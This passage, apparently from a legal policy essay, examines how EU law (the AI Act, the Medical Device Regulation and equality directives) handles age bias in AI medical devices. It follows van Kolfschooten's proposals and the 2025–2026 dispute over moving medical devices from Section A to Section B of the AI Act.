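| Article 26(11): tell people that the system helps make decisions about them | Application | No | Yes |
| Article 27: assess effects on fundamental rights before use | Application | No | Yes, for public bodies and private providers of public services |
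| Article 49: register in the EU's AI database | Application | No | Yes |
| Article 86: explain the system's role in a decision | Application | No | Yes, if the decision significantly affects the person |

The impact assessment could help against contextual bias because it requires deployers to consider whom a system will affect before they use it. But *Article 27* of the AI Act requires it only for Annex III systems. *Recital 96* lists healthcare among the public services that private organisations may provide, so some private hospitals would have to do the assessment for a triage tool. Even a public hospital wouldn't have to do one for a nodule detector, because that isn't an Annex III system.

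Van Kolfschooten also observed that the proposal gave patients no individual rights. The adopted Act does include one, which RGPD's *Article 86* reproduces. A person can ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, if they think the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An older patient could use this right if a triage tool gave them low priority, but the AI Act would not give them this right if a nodule detector missed their cancer.

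Her most important factual error about the Act was expecting its public database to include every AI medical device, which would have given patients and doctors more information than EUDAMED does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*, only the high-risk systems in Annex III have to be registered, so the requirement covers a triage tool but not a nodule detector. Elsewhere in her article, van Kolfschooten herself describes the database as one for "stand-alone" systems, the proposal's term for systems like those in Annex III.

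The registration duty formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so probably no one has to register one before then.

### Guidance, expertise and public information

Van Kolfschooten thought EU authorities were unlikely to follow the US regulator, which had begun to publish a common approach to the clinical evaluation of AI devices. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), the expert committee on devices, published MDCG 2025-6, a Q&A on how the MDR and the AI Act apply together. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), manufacturers can combine much of the work of complying with the two laws, and the AI Act doesn't change a device's MDR class. GMP Publishing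 notes that the guidance also covers data quality and bias mitigation.

This partly answers her complaint about missing guidance. But MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* states that its views are neither legally binding nor the Commission's official position. It also explains how to apply two laws together, whereas notified bodies need a common test for bias that specifies age groups and an acceptable gap between them.

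The AI Act lets a provider describe planned changes to a system in the first assessment and then make them after approval without a new assessment. Van Kolfschooten welcomed this rule in the proposal, and the adopted Act keeps it. It should speed up the correction of biases if the plan covers the necessary retraining, but an unexpected bias may still require a change outside the plan.

The 2026 amendment also addresses the expertise of notified bodies. Those that already certify medical devices can check them against the AI Act if authorities have assessed their competence, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. They must also specify which types of AI they can assess, such as systems that process images. This should make it harder for a body without the right skills to approve a device. The amendment doesn't solve the shortage of staff, and it gives these bodies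 more work.

EUDAMED has made some progress since 2023. In November 2025 the Commission declared four of its six modules ready and made their use mandatory from 28 May 2026. The four include the modules for devices and certificates, but not those for incident reports and clinical studies. More complete registration makes it easier to find out which devices exist, but most AI devices still don't need a public performance summary, let alone one with results by age.

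National bodies that enforce equality law may be able to learn more than the public. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain documents that the authorities supervising AI systems hold under the Act, if they need the documents for their work. Where necessary, those authorities must request the documents from the provider or the hospital.

### When the duties begin

Most of the AI Act's duties for medical devices don't apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed duties include the bias examination in Article 10 and the hospital duties in Article 26. Van Kolfschooten warned in 2023 that the Act's effect would depend on standards that didn't exist yet. The literacy duty and the permission to use sensitive data already apply.

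The Commission could also narrow these duties before they apply. By 2 August 2027 it has to specify where product laws such as the MDR already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act requirements, which could include those in Article 10. Van Kolfschooten's criticisms are a good argument against limiting the requirements on bias, since the MDR has no equally detailed rule on examining training data.

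Products already on the market when the duties take effect may be exempt for much longer. If a company sells the first unit of a nodule detector in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The protection many older patients get will therefore depend on whether their hospital counts as a public authority.

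## What discrimination law adds and what she proposes

A law about product certificates is little help to a patient who suspects that a hospital passed her over because of her age. She would look to discrimination law instead, but in the EU that law has a large gap in healthcare.

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on any ground, including age. Van Kolfschooten notes that the Charter also recognises older people's right to a life of dignity and independence (Article 25) and a right to healthcare in accordance with national law (Article 35). But the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and they run their hospitals mostly under their own laws.

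EU directives, which member states must turn into national law, are more specific. They ban discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to healthcare. The directive on age dates from 2000 and applies only to work. It protects a 60-year-old nurse if her hospital won't promote her because of her age, but not an 84-year-old patient if the same hospital won't treat him because of his. Van Kolfschooten writes in her introduction that EU law prohibits age discrimination. This is too broad for healthcare, as her own list of obstacles later shows.

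In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to close this gap. It would extend protection on grounds of age, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation to areas such as healthcare, education and housing. It needs the unanimous support of the member states, which it still didn't have in 2025. The directive wouldn't ban every use of age in medicine, because it would let member states allow differences in treatment that are necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. A country could probably still invite only women between 50 and 69 for breast screening if the evidence supported those limits.

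### How an older patient's claim might go

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to decide which patients with heart failure should see a specialist. The tool learned from records in which doctors rarely referred anyone over 80, so it gives an 84-year-old woman a low score. Her doctor accepts the score, and she gets worse for months before another doctor refers her.

To rely on Article 21 of the Charter, she must show that her case involves the implementation of EU law. Her lawyer could argue that it does because the tool needed a certificate under the MDR. The hospital would reply that the certificate concerns the product, while the referral was an ordinary decision in a national health system. Her argument should become stronger once the AI Act's duties for hospitals begin, because EU law would then require the hospital to oversee and monitor the tool, but a court would still have to accept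 that those duties bring the referral within EU law.

She could try a claim based on sex, which EU law does cover in healthcare. Suppose, with invented figures, that among patients who need a specialist, the tool refers 90% of men and women under 75, 85% of men aged 75 or over, and 60% of women aged 75 or over. If 80% of these patients of each sex are under 75, the overall rates are 89% for men and 84% for women. A court might give little weight to a five-point gap. The gap between older women and older men is 25 points, but to rely on it she has to base her claim on sex and age together.

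Van Kolfschooten lists such combined grounds as a second obstacle, which the EU's Court of Justice made harder to overcome in its 2016 *Parris* judgment. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme required couples to marry or enter a civil partnership before the employee turned 60, but Irish law didn't recognise civil partnerships until Parris was 64. The court found no discrimination based on either sexual orientation or age, and held that the two grounds together couldn't create a new category of discrimination when neither was enough alone. The woman in the example is in a worse position than Parris because EU law covered both of his grounds at work, but covers only one of hers in healthcare. The 2023 pay transparency directive recognises discrimination based on sex combined with other grounds, but it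 only concerns pay.

Her third obstacle is proof. AI systems can be "black boxes", so a patient may be unable to show that her age caused a low score. Proof is difficult, but van Kolfschooten probably puts too much weight on the model's opacity. Indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, depends on the practice's effects. An expert could compare referral rates by age, or enter the woman's record again with her age changed to 54, without knowing how the model works inside. But the patient lacks the access to the tool and to other patients' records that these tests require.

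The equality directives make discrimination somewhat easier to prove. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. But this rule applies only to claims under the directives, which don't cover age discrimination in healthcare.

National law may offer more. Ireland, for example, bans age discrimination in services, but its Equal Status Act makes an exception for different treatment that results solely from a clinical judgement about diagnosis or treatment. The hospital would say the doctor's decision was such a judgement. The woman could reply that the doctor only copied a score. That might be a good argument if the records contain no separate assessment.

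A patient could also sue for her injury instead of claiming discrimination. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and it lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it compensates for harm rather than unequal treatment. If a doctor never offers an older patient a useful app, there may be no defective product, and the patient may never learn that the app existed.

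### A charter of digital patients' rights

Some tools could disadvantage older patients without using their age. In *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights*, van Kolfschooten (2024) discusses "proxy discrimination", which means sorting people by a seemingly neutral category, such as postcode, in a way that disproportionately harms a protected group. In a medical tool, a long list of past prescriptions could work as a proxy for old age. Changing the recorded age from 84 to 54, as in the test above, would then make little difference to the score.

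She describes proxy discrimination as a new form of discrimination that the law doesn't directly cover. But *CHEZ*, the case she cites, shows that EU law can sometimes apply to it. The case concerned electricity meters mounted too high for customers to read in a district known for its Roma population. The Court of Justice treated this as possible discrimination linked to ethnic origin, even though the practice applied to everyone in the district. EU directives prohibit discrimination in services based on ethnic origin but not age, so an older patient making the same argument about prescriptions would have no directive to base it on.

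Van Kolfschooten proposes a separate legal instrument for patients. She identifies five groups of rights that all member states already recognise in some form: access to healthcare, privacy and confidentiality, information, autonomy, and an effective remedy. Their exact meaning varies by country, so patients have unequal protection. She would put these rights into one EU charter, adapt them to AI, and add new ones, including a right not to be subject to automated medical decision-making and a right to meaningful human contact.

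She treats discrimination mainly as a threat to access. A diagnostic tool that performs badly for Hispanic and Asian women can deny them treatment by missing their disease. Tools that require digital skills or an expensive phone also limit access. A right of access that covered both problems would be broader than product law. An older man who couldn't use a hospital's online form could complain about the form without showing that anything was wrong with the AI.

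The right to human contact might help him too, if it meant he could describe his symptoms to a nurse instead. But it would do less for the woman whose doctor accepted a low score, because she did see a human. She would need a right to the doctor's independent judgement.

Van Kolfschooten admits that adopting a charter wouldn't ensure that it is implemented in medical practice. The charter is still only a scholar's proposal, and it faces a political problem because member states guard their control over healthcare and haven't agreed on the much narrower 2008 proposal.

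### Her proposals for device law

The reforms in her 2023 article are more modest. She picked three that she thought lawmakers could still add while they were negotiating the AI Act:

- **Registration by health professionals.** The duty to register AI systems in the Act's public database could extend to the professionals who use them. This would show where a tool is in use, but not which patients get it. Lawmakers would also have to widen the database, which leaves out most AI medical devices.
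- **Public clinical evaluations.** EUDAMED could give the public access to clinical evaluation information for class IIa and IIb devices. A doctor could then check whether a maker had tested a nodule detector on patients of 84. Makers would also have to report results by age.
- **A link between the databases.** When van Kolfschooten wrote, EUDAMED showed whether a device was software but not whether it used AI. Connecting it to the AI database would tell doctors more about what they were using.

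All three would provide information without obliging anyone to act on it. They could reveal technical bias, and a map of where tools are used might show that hospitals with many older patients lack them. None of the three would change the mind of a doctor who assumes that an 84-year-old patient can't manage an app.

Her larger proposal is to judge a device by its effect on patients and health professionals at every stage of its life. She calls this a fundamental rights approach and contrasts it with the EU's focus on the product itself. In the heart failure example, the maker would have to ask why so few of the patients over 80 in its records had seen a specialist. Before buying the tool, the hospital would have to ask what happens to patients with low scores, and later it would have to check whether older patients were getting fewer referrals than they needed.

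This proposal clearly covers contextual bias, but it is her least developed. She doesn't specify who would judge a tool, how large a difference between age groups would be acceptable, or what would happen if the tool failed. She also calls for guidance and a health-specific legal framework for data, but doesn't draft the rules.

In an opinion piece, van Kolfschooten, Lau and van Oirschot make more concrete demands. They want stronger protection of health data, broader and better datasets, and stricter market approval for AI devices. They also want developers to disclose how they built their algorithms, assess the quality of their data and the effects of possible biases, and make sure the algorithms can be explained. These demands mostly concern technical bias. They sensibly caution that even with better data, risks can remain for people with rare conditions.

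Their other four demands extend to clinical practice. Training health practitioners about bias in AI has the best support, since interventions against age bias have reduced age-based treatment decisions in breast cancer care. The training would have to address ageism directly, though, because a course on how algorithms work might not change a doctor's assumptions about older patients.

They also want a public EU-wide system that records the use of health AI and informs the patients concerned. The woman in the example would then have learned that a tool helped decide her referral, which she needs to know before she can challenge the decision. The system wouldn't help patients who never got a tool unless it also recorded people who were eligible for one.

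Mandatory impact assessments for all health AI, with regular oversight, would make hospitals consider such patients in advance. This would in effect extend the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment from triage tools to nodule detectors. Finally, better infrastructure and access to innovative treatment would address systemic bias, but would cost much more than her other demands.

### The dispute over Section A and Section B

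By late 2025 the debate had moved from adding protections to keeping those already in the AI Act. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. AI in products covered by Section A, which includes the MDR, has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to AI in products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU is supposed to take the Act's requirements for AI systems into account when it writes later rules under each Section B law.

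Two separate bills could have moved medical devices from one section to the other. The Commission presented the first, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and it became the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The Commission's text proposed to delay the requirements for medical devices but to keep applying them directly. The second bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December, proposed to reform the MDR and the related law on diagnostic tests. It would delete both laws from Section A and add them to Section B.

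The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) objected and wanted to keep the existing system. It argued that the AI Act already contains simplifications for medical devices, that the Commission had published guidance on combining the two laws, and that the sector needed stable rules.

Meanwhile, members of the European Parliament put a similar change into the Digital Omnibus. Van Kolfschooten opposed it in *Medical AI at Risk*, a Health Action International brief she published on 24 March 2026 with Barry Solaiman, who researches law and medical ethics, and Daria Onitiu, who researches technology regulation. They asked Parliament to reject two amendments that would abolish Section A and move its laws to Section B. They warned that AI medical devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it.

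The brief cites her 2023 article for the claim that product safety law doesn't fully address biased training data and unequal outcomes between groups of patients. In 2023 she had criticised the AI Act for leaving contextual bias unregulated, but by the time of the brief she was defending the Act, partly because the adopted text had added duties for hospitals.

Parliament nevertheless adopted a position on 26 March that removed Section A entirely, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). The device assessment under the MDR would become the main route to market, and only the relevant parts of the AI Act would apply directly.

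### Industry's case and her reply

MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology companies, had campaigned for this approach from the start. It wanted the AI requirements inside the MDR so that companies wouldn't face overlapping obligations. If the AI Act restates many of the MDR's requirements in different words, the maker of a nodule detector spends time on paperwork that it could spend on testing.

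MedTech Europe denied in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, published in April, that patients would lose protection. The association wrote that human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging would remain, and that specialised notified bodies would check them as part of the device assessment. Van Kolfschooten's earlier work gives this argument some support, because she worried in 2023 that notified bodies were overstretched, and a single procedure could leave them more time to look for age bias.

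But the European Parliament described its position differently in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which states that obligations under the AI Act "can be less stringent" for products that sectoral laws already regulate. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing would become weaker.

One of the brief's two replies to industry that matter most for older patients concerns timing. Under Section B, the protections would depend on future rules and standards, with no guarantee of when they would arrive or what they would contain. Health Action International argues that safeguards must apply immediately because hospitals already use these systems. This overstates what Section A offers, since most of the duties won't start until August 2028. The argument would be stronger if it claimed only that a late start date is better than none.

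The other reply, about hospitals and doctors, is stronger. It repeats her 2023 criticism that the MDR largely ignores how people use a device. If medical devices are removed from Section A, hospitals could lose their duties to monitor AI tools and train staff. MedTech Europe's list of surviving safeguards doesn't address this, because it covers only the requirements for a system and the checks by a notified body. Moving those requirements into the MDR could preserve the examination of training data for bias but still leave nobody responsible for noticing that a hospital's tool keeps passing over 84-year-old patients.

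The brief also disputes that the change would simplify the law. The AI Act already lets makers combine its requirements with the MDR assessment, so they can avoid some of the duplication. Rewriting the requirements separately for each type of product could produce inconsistent standards. This is a fair point about the law as a whole, though a company that makes only medical devices may not care whether other products, such as lifts, have different rules.

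### The May agreement and the December vote

In May 2026, negotiators from Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement that kept medical devices under the high-risk rules. MedTech Europe attributed this to the Council's insistence on parallel requirements under both laws. Van Kolfschooten and her co-authors got the result they wanted, but there is no evidence that their brief caused it. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

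The agreement didn't settle the Commission's other bill, the MDR reform, which became the main forum for the same question, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) had expected. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, asked lawmakers to leave the device laws in Section A, as they had just agreed to do. In July, Parliament's public health committee considered a draft report by the German conservative Oliver Schenk, according to a European Parliament agenda (2026). In September, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could still take medical devices out of the AI Act.

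The committee voted on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal but added some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The same day, TÜV-Verband criticised the reform for reducing independent checks and creating exemptions from the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, but its description is consistent with the committee having kept the move to Section B. Neither account shows which of the Act's duties would remain under the committee's text.

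The vote doesn't change the law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the reform. The Council defended direct AI Act requirements in the spring. If they move medical devices to Section B without writing new duties for hospitals into the MDR, the AI Act's duties to oversee and monitor these devices could disappear before they apply.
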